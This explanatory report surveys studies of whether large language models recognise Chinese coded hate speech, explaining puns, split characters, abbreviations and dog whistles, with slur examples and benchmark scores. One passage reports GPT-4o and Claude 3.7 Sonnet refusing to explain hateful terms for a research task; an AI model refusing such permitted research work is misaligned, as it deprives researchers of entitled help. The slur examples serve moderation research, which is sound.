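# Coded hate speech in Chinese: whether large language models recognise it, and how the prompt changes their answers

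## What is coded hate speech, and why is it hard to spot in Chinese?

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group trait such as race, sex, region, religion or sexual orientation. In coded hate speech, the writer hides the hostile meaning in an altered or innocent-looking expression, so that the intended readers understand it but outsiders and automatic filters often miss it. Many such expressions circulate on Chinese internet forums. Researchers now test whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recognise them.

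Coded hate is more common in some discussions than in others. In *Fine-Grained Chinese Hate Speech Understanding*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied posts from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Tieba, a large collection of forums. In their test set, 502 of 1,605 posts contained a coded hate term. The posts came from heated threads about gender, race, region and sexuality, so the share across the two sites as a whole is surely lower.

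### Hate, insult and slang

The United Nations' working definition of hate speech, from its 2019 Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, covers any communication that attacks or disparages people for who they are. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, this includes images, gestures and memes as well as words, but not criticism of a state, a public official or a religious doctrine. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, so each research team writes its own rules.

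Offensive language is a wider category than hate speech. In *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built ToxiCN, a set of 12,011 comments that several later tests are based on. They labelled 6,461 comments toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Of these, 5,645 were hate speech and 816 were merely offensive, such as a curse over a lost game. In *STATE ToxiCN*, Bai, Yin and colleagues (2025) label the cruel insult "No one will ever like you, you idiot" as non-hate because it attacks one person and no group. Toxicity also differs from profanity, which is a matter of vocabulary. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* that a veiled attack is still toxic even if it contains no obscenities.

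Some posts don't fit neatly into these categories. ToxiCN classes 913 posts as hate speech even though they only report or condemn discrimination, such as "My friend said Henan people often steal manhole covers." A post that condemns a slur would hardly count as hate speech under the UN wording, so a model that doesn't flag it is marked wrong on this dataset for a defensible judgement. Human annotators also disagreed, even about whether a comment was toxic. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to implicit hate, which some annotators found too mild to call toxic.

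Most coded language on the Chinese internet is harmless. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,001 internet buzzwords for *CIBuzzBench*, including many puns, abbreviations and ironic phrases, and labelled 2,574 of them (85.8%) non-harmful. They counted a term as harmful only if its common online use attacks a person, group or identity, so self-mockery and gloom did not qualify. This definition is still broader than hate speech, because it includes attacks on individuals. Sarcasm can also be harmless, as in Ren and colleagues' example of someone who thanks a friend for choosing a film that gave them the best nap of their life.

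### Two families of coded terms

Bai and colleagues compiled a lexicon of 830 coded hate terms from real forum posts and sorted them into two families. Sound-or-character variants, which they call "phono-graphemic variation terms", change how a word sounds or how people write it. For example, 默 (mò) is an everyday character meaning "silence". It combines 黑, "black", with 犬, "dog", and some users write it as a slur against Black people. The annotators labelled one post in *STATE ToxiCN* racist, although its literal translation, "Silence, I really hate it", sounds odd but harmless.

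The other family, "hateful semantic terms", consists of terms that keep their original spelling but are hateful in meaning. 小仙女 (xiǎo xiānnǚ), "little fairy", used to be a compliment for a beautiful or gentle woman, but writers now often use it to sneer at women they consider rude. Much of this family is figurative hate, which is expressed through metaphor, irony, euphemism or insinuation. The family also includes dog whistles, which seem neutral to most people but carry a hostile meaning for an in-group. Bai and colleagues give the example of the ordinary word for "tank", which some forum users apply to women with larger bodies.

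The division is uneven because terms hateful by meaning are simply those left after annotators remove the altered spellings, so the group mixes slang profanities, cultural allusions and subcultural in-jokes. It is still useful because readers need different skills to understand each group. They have to decode an altered spelling to understand 默 in the hostile sense, whereas "little fairy" is written normally, so they have to know how a community uses the phrase and then judge the tone.

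Some coded hate contains no special term, so a lexicon can't help detect it. Lu and colleagues cite a comment that 400 points are enough for a student from Beijing to get into Tsinghua University. To see the regional resentment in it, a reader must know that the entrance exam is scored out of 750, that 400 is a poor result and that Tsinghua is one of the best universities in China. Every model they trained missed it.

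### Six code types

In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) collected names of rhetorical devices and of ways in which new internet words form, kept those with entries in both the Chinese and the English Wikipedia, and dropped near-duplicates. Three annotators then applied the remaining ten labels, plus "none", to 200 ToxiCN posts. The six most frequent labels covered about 80% of the posts and became the final list.

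| Code type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | The intended message contradicts the literal one, often through praise | 小仙女, "little fairy", as a sneer at women |
| Metaphor | The writer likens a group to something else, often an animal | "Big fat pig" for overweight women |
| Pun | Characters with a similar sound stand in for the intended word | An innocuous phrase that sounds like an insult to women |
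| Argot | The expression belongs to one community and puzzles outsiders | "Getting greened" for being cheated on by a partner |
| Abbreviation | A short form replaces the full word | txl for *tóngxìngliàn*, "homosexual" |
| Idiom | The expression is colloquial, often from a regional dialect | A word for gay men that Hong Kong usage made popular |

These six types do not correspond to the two families. Bai and colleagues class the Hong Kong word as a sound variant because one of its characters imitates the English "gay", while Wei and colleagues class it as an idiom. The merged character 默 does not fit well into any of the six. Lu and colleagues call that device "deformation", a label Wei and colleagues tried but dropped because it was rare in their sample. The three annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43. The list is best read as a set of terms for describing how a post works,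 since one post can easily fit two or three types.

A post can also use a code type without being hateful. "Getting greened" is gossip, and txl can be a neutral description. Wei and colleagues make the same point, although they designed the list as background knowledge to put into a model's instructions. In one mistake they report, someone used xswl, an abbreviation meaning roughly "LOL", to laugh at another user's signature, and a model called the comment implicit hate.

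### What the writing system contributes

Mandarin has few syllables for its many characters. In *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, Zheng and Zhou (2026) cite about 1,300 distinct syllables, tones included, against 8,105 characters in the official standard table, or roughly six characters per syllable. Whole words can also sound the same. In pinyin, the standard Latin-letter spelling of Mandarin, *qíshì* can be 骑士, "knight", or 歧视, "discrimination". When Zheng and Zhou matched about 40,000 Chinese vocabulary items to their pinyin forms, tone marks included, about 8,300 shared a form with at least one other item, and 41 items shared a single form. English has puns too, but writers can usually find a sound-alike more easily in Chinese.

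Chinese characters also have parts, which often relate to the meaning of the whole character. *EXECUTE* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand the units of text, gives the neutral example 晚, "evening", which has 日, "sun", on the left and 免, "avoid", on the right. A reader can take in the parts together or one at a time, and a joke or slur can depend on reading them separately. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe Chinese as a language that works through shape, sound and meaning at once, so a writer can change any of the three and still be understood.

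Online, people also write Chinese words with letters, digits and emoji. They type pinyin initials to save time, but these can be ambiguous. SR may stand for *shēngrì*, "birthday", or *shārén*, "to kill someone", and readers can only tell which from context. Digits can stand for words they sound like, as in 520, which read aloud resembles the Chinese for "I love you". Emoji can replace words based on what they depict or how their names sound. Coded hate speech is hard to spot partly because people nearly always write this way out of playfulness, habit or haste, so an unusual spelling is weak evidence of bad intent.

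Chinese also has no spaces between words. A program has to work out where each word begins and ends before it can look it up, and a disguised word makes those boundaries harder to find. Context also matters a great deal. Ren and colleagues note that the same sentence can be meant quite differently on the microblogging site Weibo, the video app Douyin and Zhihu.

### Why a word list fails

The simplest filter checks each comment against a list of forbidden words. Lu and colleagues tested two such lists on the comments in ToxiCN. Their early list, mostly explicit profanity, matched 3,166 of the 6,461 toxic comments (49%) and 308 harmless ones. They then added rarer variants and implicit insults, bringing the list to 1,032 terms. The longer list matched 4,331 toxic comments (67%), but it also matched 1,162 harmless ones, almost four times as many as before.

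The list still missed a third of the toxic comments, even though the annotators had taken many of the added terms from these same comments. It would presumably do worse on new posts with newer slang.

A filter that looks only at words cannot resolve this trade-off cleanly. If a moderator bans 默, the filter blocks people who write about silence, but without the ban it misses the slur. The same problem arises with "little fairy", which some people still mean kindly. Statistical classifiers, which learn from labelled posts, can make a similar mistake. The ones that Lu and colleagues trained flagged the sentence "He has posted before that he is gay" because it contained txl, which appeared mostly in toxic comments in their training data.

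### Why tokens can hide a likeness

Large language models learn how people use expressions from vast amounts of text, which ought to help them recognise "little fairy". Altered spellings are harder to recognise because of how text enters the model. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens, each with an ID number. According to *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026), mainstream Chinese models handle characters as these numbers and discard their visual structure. The number for 默 therefore doesn't show that the character combines "black" and "dog". Two characters with the same pronunciation may also have unrelated numbers.

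In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with ten kinds of task in Chinese, English and Korean. For instance, models had to count the parts of a character or restore characters that the researchers had replaced with lookalikes. People averaged 89.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results on tasks about internal structure to "tokenizer blindness", meaning that a model receives only tokens and has no direct access to what is inside them. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks did not involve hate speech and the models date from 2025.

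The evidence on sound is thinner. Zheng and Zhou trained models from scratch and tested whether they could tell which of two characters rhymed with a third. The models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on pinyin, which spells out the sound, did just as badly, so the use of characters can't explain the failure. All the models had 134 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards.

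A model that processes text as tokens can still learn the connection from dictionaries, and from forum posts explaining that 默 means "black dog". If it is trained on enough of them, it can learn about the slur without any access to the character's shape. Only tests on altered characters can show whether today's models have done so.

### How researchers test and score a model

Such a test begins with a prompt, the full text that a researcher gives the model: the instruction, any definitions or examples, and the item to be judged. The prompt also sets the answer format, which is the kind of reply the model should give. Yang and colleagues, for example, define toxic content and tell the model to answer 1 and copy out the toxic part if a sentence is toxic, or to answer 0 if it is only a general complaint, such as that a film is bad. Wei and colleagues ask the model to choose between "implicit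 hate speech" and "neutral speech", which leaves no option for an open insult. The instruction language can also vary. Wang and colleagues gave each model the same Chinese buzzwords with instructions in English and in Chinese.

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Bai and colleagues showed commercial models one hateful and one non-hateful example before asking them to analyse a post. Wang and colleagues used zero-shot prompts in their main tests and then gave two of the models two examples each.

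A benchmark, such as CIBuzzBench, is a fixed set of labelled test items with a scoring rule. CIBuzzBench's harmfulness task gives the model only a term, without a sentence around it, while ToxiCN supplies whole comments. A model that scores well on one may therefore still score badly on the other.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 posts, of which 20 are hateful and 80 harmless, and a model flags 18 posts, 12 of them hateful.

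- **Recall** is the share of hateful items that the model catches: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are hateful: 12 of 18, or 67%.
- A **false positive** is a harmless item that the model flags as hateful. There are 6.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 63%.

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant case. However, F1 does not show which kind of mistake the model makes. The early word list for ToxiCN had a precision of 91% and a recall of 49%, for an F1 of 64%. The longer list had a precision of 79% and a recall of 67%, for an F1 of 72%. The longer list is better by this measure, but it would have flagged 854 more harmless comments.

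F1 can also be computed for the harmless posts. In the example, the model left 82 posts unflagged and was right about 74 of them, which gives an F1 of 91%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here 77%. It is higher than the 63% for the hateful posts only because it includes the harmless posts, which are more numerous and easier to classify.

Accuracy is most misleading when hateful items are scarce. Only 14.2% of the terms in CIBuzzBench are harmful, so a model that always answered "harmless" would be right 85.8% of the time. Its macro F1 would be about 46%, and its harmful-class F1, which counts only the harmful terms, would be zero. Wang and colleagues report both F1 scores for this reason.

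## Do current models know what Chinese coded terms mean?

Current models usually know roughly what a Chinese coded term means, but they often miss its exact sense and misjudge whether it is an insult. The best evidence comes from CIBuzzBench, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. These are the newest models with published results on such terms, but several already have successors, which may do better.

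### Three tasks for each term

CIBuzzBench contains 3,001 terms, 427 of which are harmful. Wang and colleagues took most of the terms from online encyclopedias of Chinese buzzwords and matched each one to a single documented meaning. All three tasks show the model the term alone.

In the explanation task, the model writes an English explanation of the term, which graders score from 0 to 5. A 5 is fully correct. A 3 is related to the right meaning but incomplete, too general or somewhat off, and a 2 mostly follows the literal wording.

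In the equivalent task, the model chooses which of four English phrases best matches the Chinese term. The three wrong options are a literal translation, a phrase on the same topic with a different meaning, and a phrase used in a similar way in conversation but with a different meaning. For example, 月老辞职了 literally means "Yue Lao has resigned", and Yue Lao is the matchmaker god of Chinese folklore. The term's documented meaning is that young people have stopped believing in destined love and now put money first. The right answer was "money over love", but all six models chose "cupid quit".

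In the harmfulness task, the model labels the term harmful or non-harmful.

### How the six models scored

People rated the explanations at 3.34 out of 5 on average when the instructions were in English and 3.43 when they were in Chinese. Both averages were closer to "partly correct" than to "mostly correct". These ratings cover 200 explanations per model in each instruction language. Wang and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to grade every explanation. Its average scores were slightly higher, at 3.63 for English instructions and 3.69 for Chinese.

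The models did better at picking equivalents, where their macro F1 averaged 83.2 with English instructions and 84.6 with Chinese ones. Random guessing would score about 25. The models did worst at labelling harm, where their harmful-class F1 averaged 57.0 and 58.8 respectively.

Wang and colleagues do not report precision or recall for harmful terms. The last two columns of this table, which covers only English instructions, show both, calculated from the two F1 scores and the numbers of harmful and harmless terms. The calculation assumes that every model gave a valid answer each time.

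| Model | Explanation, rated by people (0–5) | Equivalent, macro F1 | Harmful-class F1 | Recall of harmful terms | Precision of harmful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 88 | 66 | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 87 | 61 | 74% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.1 | 80 | 59 | 69% | 51% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.5 | 82 | 54 | 43% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.0 | 82 | 53 | 48% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.1 | 80 | 49 | 44% | 57% |

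Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score. It caught 268 of the 427 harmful terms and wrongly flagged 115 harmless ones. GPT-5.5 caught 316 but also flagged 298 harmless terms, so almost half of its flags were wrong. Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed more than half of the harmful terms. A moderator would care a great deal whether a model tends to miss harmful terms or flag harmless ones, even where the F1 scores are close.

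For comparison, a program that called every term harmful would get a harmful-class F1 of 25. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Wang and colleagues also tested, scored 26, and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 38. Size helps, but even the best of the six large models is far from reliable.

A model that can explain a term doesn't always label it correctly. Qwen3.7-Max gave the second-best explanations but labelled the smallest share of harmful terms as harmful. GPT-5.5 correctly explained "4000+", a coded curse that wishes death on someone's family, and still labelled it non-harmful.

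The equivalent scores need careful interpretation because they depend on English as well as Chinese. One test item is 口区, the character 呕 (ǒu, "to vomit") with its two parts written separately. With Chinese instructions, all six models chose "vomit", but the right answer was "eww". They had decoded the split character, which is what matters for moderation, but were marked wrong because of the tone of an English word.

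Other results suggest the task can also be too easy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, on 2,401 of the terms and tested it on the remaining 600. Its macro F1 for equivalents was 87, about the same as GPT-5.5's on those 600 terms. Before training, it had scored 55 on the full set. Yet people rated the trained model's explanations at only 2.6 out of 5. It had probably learned what right answers tend to look like rather than what the 600 unfamiliar terms mean. The explanation scores are therefore a better measure of a model's knowledge of the terms.

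### Which terms fail most

Wang and colleagues sorted the terms by how they get their meaning. The model judge's scores for explanations, averaged over the six models and both instruction languages, were as follows.

| Kind of term | Number of terms | Average score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slang of a period, place or community | 481 | 4.19 |
| Summary of a common experience | 592 | 4.00 |
| Abbreviation | 136 | 3.81 |
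| Quotation from a film, game, livestream or event | 602 | 3.53 |
| Stylistic device, such as metaphor, irony or euphemism | 792 | 3.34 |
| Homophonic pun | 398 | 3.32 |

Models did worst on homophonic puns and stylistic devices, which also had the highest error rates when models labelled terms for harm. Wang and colleagues say this is because a substituted sound or a figure of speech hides the hostility, and the terms contain no openly abusive word. Slang is easier because a direct paraphrase is usually enough to explain it.

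Some of the difference in harm labelling may come from the proportion of harmful terms in each category. A model mislabels a larger share of harmful terms than of harmless ones, so a category with a higher proportion of harmful terms will tend to have a higher error rate even if its terms are no harder to understand.

Models differ on whether puns or stylistic devices are harder to explain. With English instructions, the explanation scores for puns ranged from 2.3 for GLM-5.2 to 4.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a wider spread than for any other kind of term. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on puns (2.7) than on stylistic devices (3.2), while Gemini scored higher on puns (4.0) than on stylistic devices (3.8), its lowest score for any category. This suggests that a model can learn many established puns if its training covers them, but that even the strongest model in the test still has difficulty with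 figurative meanings.

### Knowing a term without decoding it

People don't know every internet term either, so a fair test needs a human comparison. CIBuzzBench has none for explanations, but *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has one for similar terms. It tested 18 models on defining 4,759 new Chinese expressions, again without context. Three native speakers who knew internet slang did the same for a sample and got 85.6% right. The best model, the Chinese Kimi-K2.5, got 67.7%, and GPT-5.1 got 50.9%.

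The researchers had removed harmful expressions, so these scores measure only knowledge of internet language. Safety training, which can make a model refuse or soften an answer, is unlikely to explain the gap. But the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

GPT-5.1 did particularly badly on expressions that depend on Chinese spelling. It correctly defined 47% of the abbreviations made from pinyin initials, against 77% for Kimi-K2.5. For characters split into their parts, of which there were only 23, the figures were 22% and 83%. A high rank on general tests evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can interpret Chinese online spelling.

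Zhao and colleagues also asked models for the original phrase behind a pun, with an example sentence to help. 河蟹 (héxiè), "river crab", sounds like 和谐 (héxié), "harmony", and internet users use it ironically for the deletion of online posts. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained all of this correctly when it defined the term, but when asked for the original phrase, it answered "delete" instead of 和谐.

DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to restore 24% of the Chinese puns it had defined correctly. For Kimi-K2.5, the figure was 28%. The true failure rates are somewhat lower, because an answer with one extra character counted as wrong. Still, the models often gave a word with the same meaning instead of the word with the same sound.

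The researchers attribute this to people using these expressions online all the time but rarely explaining where they come from. A model can therefore learn "river crab" as a vocabulary item without connecting it to "harmony" by sound. If so, learning hundreds of established puns would be of limited help with a new one.

### What a sentence adds

Most moderation involves whole posts, and seeing an expression in a sentence can help a model define it. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define 1,058 of the expressions in CNeo-Bench. When Zhao and colleagues added one sentence that used the expression, the models defined 37% to 50% of them, and with three sentences they defined 53% to 67%. A language model wrote these sentences after being given the definitions, so they may reveal more about the meaning than an ordinary post does.

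*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise toxic expressions in full sentences. One such expression is "Android", which some users apply to people they regard as poor or low-class, in contrast to iPhone owners. The test had 490 toxic sentences and 134 harmless ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, caught 55.8% of the toxic sentences, Qwen3-Max caught 85.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 91.8%. Gemini's overall accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only about four of the harmless sentences.

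These figures look far better than the CIBuzzBench ones, but the two tests differ in more than context. Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-Max to draft sentences illustrating each term's toxic meaning, and people then checked the sentences. Such sentences are likely to be clearer than real posts. Their definition of toxic also extends well beyond hate speech, to sexual euphemisms and veiled references to crime.

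The comparison between models is more informative because they all judged the same sentences. Newer models generally did better, which Cui and colleagues attribute to more recent knowledge. That is probably part of the reason, but newer models also tend to be more capable overall.

### Finding and explaining hateful terms in real posts

Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test of coded hate terms. They asked six models to list every hateful term in real forum posts, then counted how many of the coded terms marked by annotators the models listed. The table gives recall under their lenient scoring, which accepts partial matches.

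| Model | All coded terms | Sound-or-character variants | Terms hateful by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 70% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 38% | 45% |

When the models had to copy out exactly the right characters, recall fell to 64% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for GPT-4o. Many of these extra errors are probably about where a term begins and ends rather than what it means. Bai and colleagues did not measure precision, so a model that listed half the words in a post as hateful would have scored well.

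Altered spellings were harder for some models to find, but not all. The two best models found slightly more of them than of the terms that are hateful by meaning, while Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o found fewer. An odd spelling can signal a coded term, which may help a model that is already treating the text as suspicious, whereas a dog whistle such as "tank" is spelled normally.

The results were different when models had to explain the terms. Bai and colleagues recruited seven new annotators to explain 100 examples. GPT-4o then compared each human explanation with a model's and picked the better one. DeepSeek-V3 won 73% of its comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 58%, while Llama 3.3 lost 55%. All the models did worse on terms altered by sound or character. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, won 77% of the time for terms hateful by meaning and 64% for altered ones. Bai and colleagues argue that altered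 terms are harder because a model must identify the original word before it can interpret it.

A win rate of 73% doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is better than an expert. The annotators were new to the project, and the judge, GPT-4o, had found the fewest coded terms of any model. It may well have chosen fluent explanations over correct ones. The gap between the two families of terms is more convincing than the win rates, because the same judge scored both.

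GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced no explanations of their own because their safety features stopped them from answering. They also had the two lowest recall scores. They may have withheld some terms they could identify, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model doesn't know the terms. Bai and colleagues did not test this possibility.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4o, but both are old models. In CIBuzzBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 took the top two places for labelling harm.

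### Slang that disguises whole sentences

Some internet users disguise most of a sentence at once. Chouxiang (抽象, "abstract") is a style of slang that developed among viewers of Chinese livestreams from about 2015. It mixes puns, split characters, dialect and emoji. A writer might write 主包 (zhǔ bāo), literally "main bag", instead of 主播 (zhǔ bō), "streamer", or use a banana emoji for the word "banana". Early users often wrote abuse this way, but people now use it mostly to joke.

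In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Mouse from 1,099 such expressions and tested 14 models on six tasks. The results for three of the strongest models show how much performance depends on the task.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into standard Chinese (share of points) | 44% | 45% | 49% |
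| Name the writer's intention, from eight kinds (balanced accuracy) | 28% | 32% | 26% |
| Say whether the code uses sound, shape or meaning (balanced accuracy) | 56% | 55% | 53% |
| Label as toxic or not (accuracy) | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Pick the right meaning from several options (accuracy) | 82% | 94% | 75% |
| Pick the expression that fits a conversation (accuracy) | 56% | 78% | 53% |

Recognising a meaning among several options is far easier than producing it. Doubao-Seed-1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, picked the right meaning 94% of the time in a multiple-choice task but earned less than half the points for translation. The multiple-choice tasks had only 100 items each, so chance could explain differences of a few points, but this gap is much too large for that.

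The models could hardly tell how a code worked. No model scored above 56% on identifying whether an expression uses sound, shape or meaning, where random answers would score 50%. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for puns. A model may correctly interpret an expression and still be poor at identifying how the writer created it.

The best model mislabelled a quarter of the expressions when classifying them as toxic or harmless, while guessing would mislabel about half. All the models also translated toxic expressions less accurately than harmless ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because people disguise abuse more heavily to get it past moderators. Models may instead be losing points for toning down insults in translation, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

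DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the translations, and its grades agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 150, so the low scores are credible. Its narrow lead over the other two models is less credible because it graded its own translations.

Lin and colleagues also gave the conversation task to five people. The three who knew Chouxiang culture scored 95%, and the two who did not scored 64%. The group is tiny, but the gap suggests that human performance on coded language depends heavily on who is tested. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower than the Chinese speakers who had never taken part in the subculture, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored between the two groups.

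### Noticing a code is different from finding hate

A model might notice that a writer is hiding something without knowing what it is. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested models on this using Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. In the real example behind the title, 报吃 (bào chī), "newspaper eat", stands for 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī), "not tasty", which sounds similar when said quickly. A Chinese reader can work out the warning about the food, but the restaurant owner sees nonsense.

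The researchers labelled 7,744 reviews and found coded language in 900 of them. They gave each model a definition of the term and some examples, then asked whether a review contained coded language.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 43% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 68% | 46% |

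The larger models noticed most of the codes, which the writers mainly used to complain about a meal or to be playful. The most common code, which appeared 102 times, was 滴 (dī), "drip", used in place of the everyday particle 的 (de) to make a sentence sound cute. Another was 炒鸡 (chǎo jī), "fried chicken", for 超级 (chāojí), "super". A filter that treated every code as a sign of hate would remove both negative and positive restaurant reviews.

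Wan and colleagues also asked the models to guess how many stars each reviewer had given. GPT-5-mini's average squared error was 0.52 for ordinary reviews and 0.68 for coded ones. It fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with plain words, so the codes had caused most of the increase. DeepSeek-V3.2's error was 0.47 for ordinary reviews, 0.80 for coded ones and 0.82 after decoding, so something else about the coded reviews, perhaps their brevity or mixed tone, made the writer's opinion hard to judge.

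A detector of codes would also miss hateful terms with an ordinary spelling, such as "little fairy".

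## Do models recognise hate disguised by changed sounds or characters?

Models recognise much of the hate disguised this way, but they miss more disguised posts than plain ones. The gap varies a lot from test to test, partly because researchers create or collect the disguises in different ways. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025. The tests cover offensive or toxic language in general, including insults to individuals, so none of them measures hate speech alone.

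### The first large test

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with 4,582 ToxiCN posts, half of them offensive. Where possible, they chose harmless posts that contained words from a list of insults, so that a model couldn't succeed just by spotting those words. They then used a program to make two altered copies of both the offensive and the harmless posts, one with characters replaced by others that sound alike and one with words replaced by emoji. They aimed to change about 30% of each post.

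The paper tests GPT-4o and three small open models, which were first trained on COLD, an older set of offensive and harmless Chinese posts. The table gives macro F1 scores for prompts with instructions in Chinese.

| Model | Plain posts | Sound-alike characters | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 70.0 | 66.9 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 66.6 | 64.9 |

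Every score was lower on disguised posts, but only by 2 to 7 points. GPT-4o did better on disguised posts than the small models did on plain ones, so the small models' difficulty with plain posts was a bigger problem for them than the disguise.

Some of GPT-4o's errors had little to do with the disguise. One post said that 奇趣蛋 (qíqù dàn), "surprise eggs", were better off rolling around. The term is a slur for overweight women, but GPT-4o interpreted the post as a joke about chocolate eggs with toys inside. The program had changed only one character, in the word for "better", and left the slur unchanged. GPT-4o evidently didn't recognise the slur and would presumably have failed on the plain post too. In another case, it correctly called a post offensive, but only after misreading a disguised word as a reference to domestic violence.

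### Adding changes of shape and order

In May 2025, Yang and colleagues published a larger benchmark called CNTP. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the toxic words in 2,533 ToxiCN posts, and human checkers found it was correct 98.6% of the time. A program then altered those words in eight ways. Three change how the characters look, for instance by replacing simplified characters with traditional ones. Three use the word's sound, for instance by writing it in pinyin. The other two reorder characters or use emoji. The researchers discarded versions that people rated below 3 out of 5 for readability, which left 20,087 altered posts with an average rating of 3.9.

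The table shows the share of toxic posts that each model caught when instructed in Chinese. The last three columns are averages over the kinds of change in each group, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Plain | Changed look | Changed sound | Changed order or emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 91% | 82% | 71% | 86% |
| GLM-4-Air | 89% | 79% | 65% | 80% |
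| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 78% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 78% | 64% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 72% | 57% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 66% | 52% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 72% | 66% | 51% | 64% |

On average, the models caught 86% of the plain posts and 71% of the altered ones. With English instructions, all nine caught fewer altered posts. Chinese models had no consistent advantage over American ones. Qwen-turbo's detection rate fell very little when posts were disguised, while DeepSeek-V3's fell more than GPT-4o's.

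Results vary widely within the groups. Traditional characters did not reduce detection for seven of the nine models, probably because they are standard writing and appear constantly in training data. GPT-4o caught more of the posts with traditional characters (94%) than of the plain ones (81%). The mixture of two scripts may have made it more likely to flag a post.

All of the benchmark's altered posts are toxic, so a model that flagged every post with odd spelling would score highly. This is a real risk, since GPT-4o-mini began to flag many harmless posts after Yang and colleagues trained it on only ten examples. ToxiCloakCN guards against this better because it also contains altered harmless posts.

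### Disguises that people wrote themselves

Disguises generated by a program may not resemble the ones people use, so Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected real comments from the Chinese social media platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu) for *Lost in Pronunciation*. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, has 250 offensive and 250 harmless comments, each with at least one word replaced by something that sounds similar. Three native speakers labelled the comments and agreed well (kappa about 0.82).

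In one offensive comment, the writer tells someone they are like water, because even after boiling they are still 沸物 (fèiwù), "boiling stuff", which sounds the same as 废物 (fèiwù), "good-for-nothing". The harmless comments contain jokes and typing errors, such as 李姐 (Lǐ jiě), "Sister Li", for 理解 (lǐjiě), "understand".

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88% | 54% | 67% |
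| QwQ-32B | 81% | 57% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78% | 52% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 42% | 56% |

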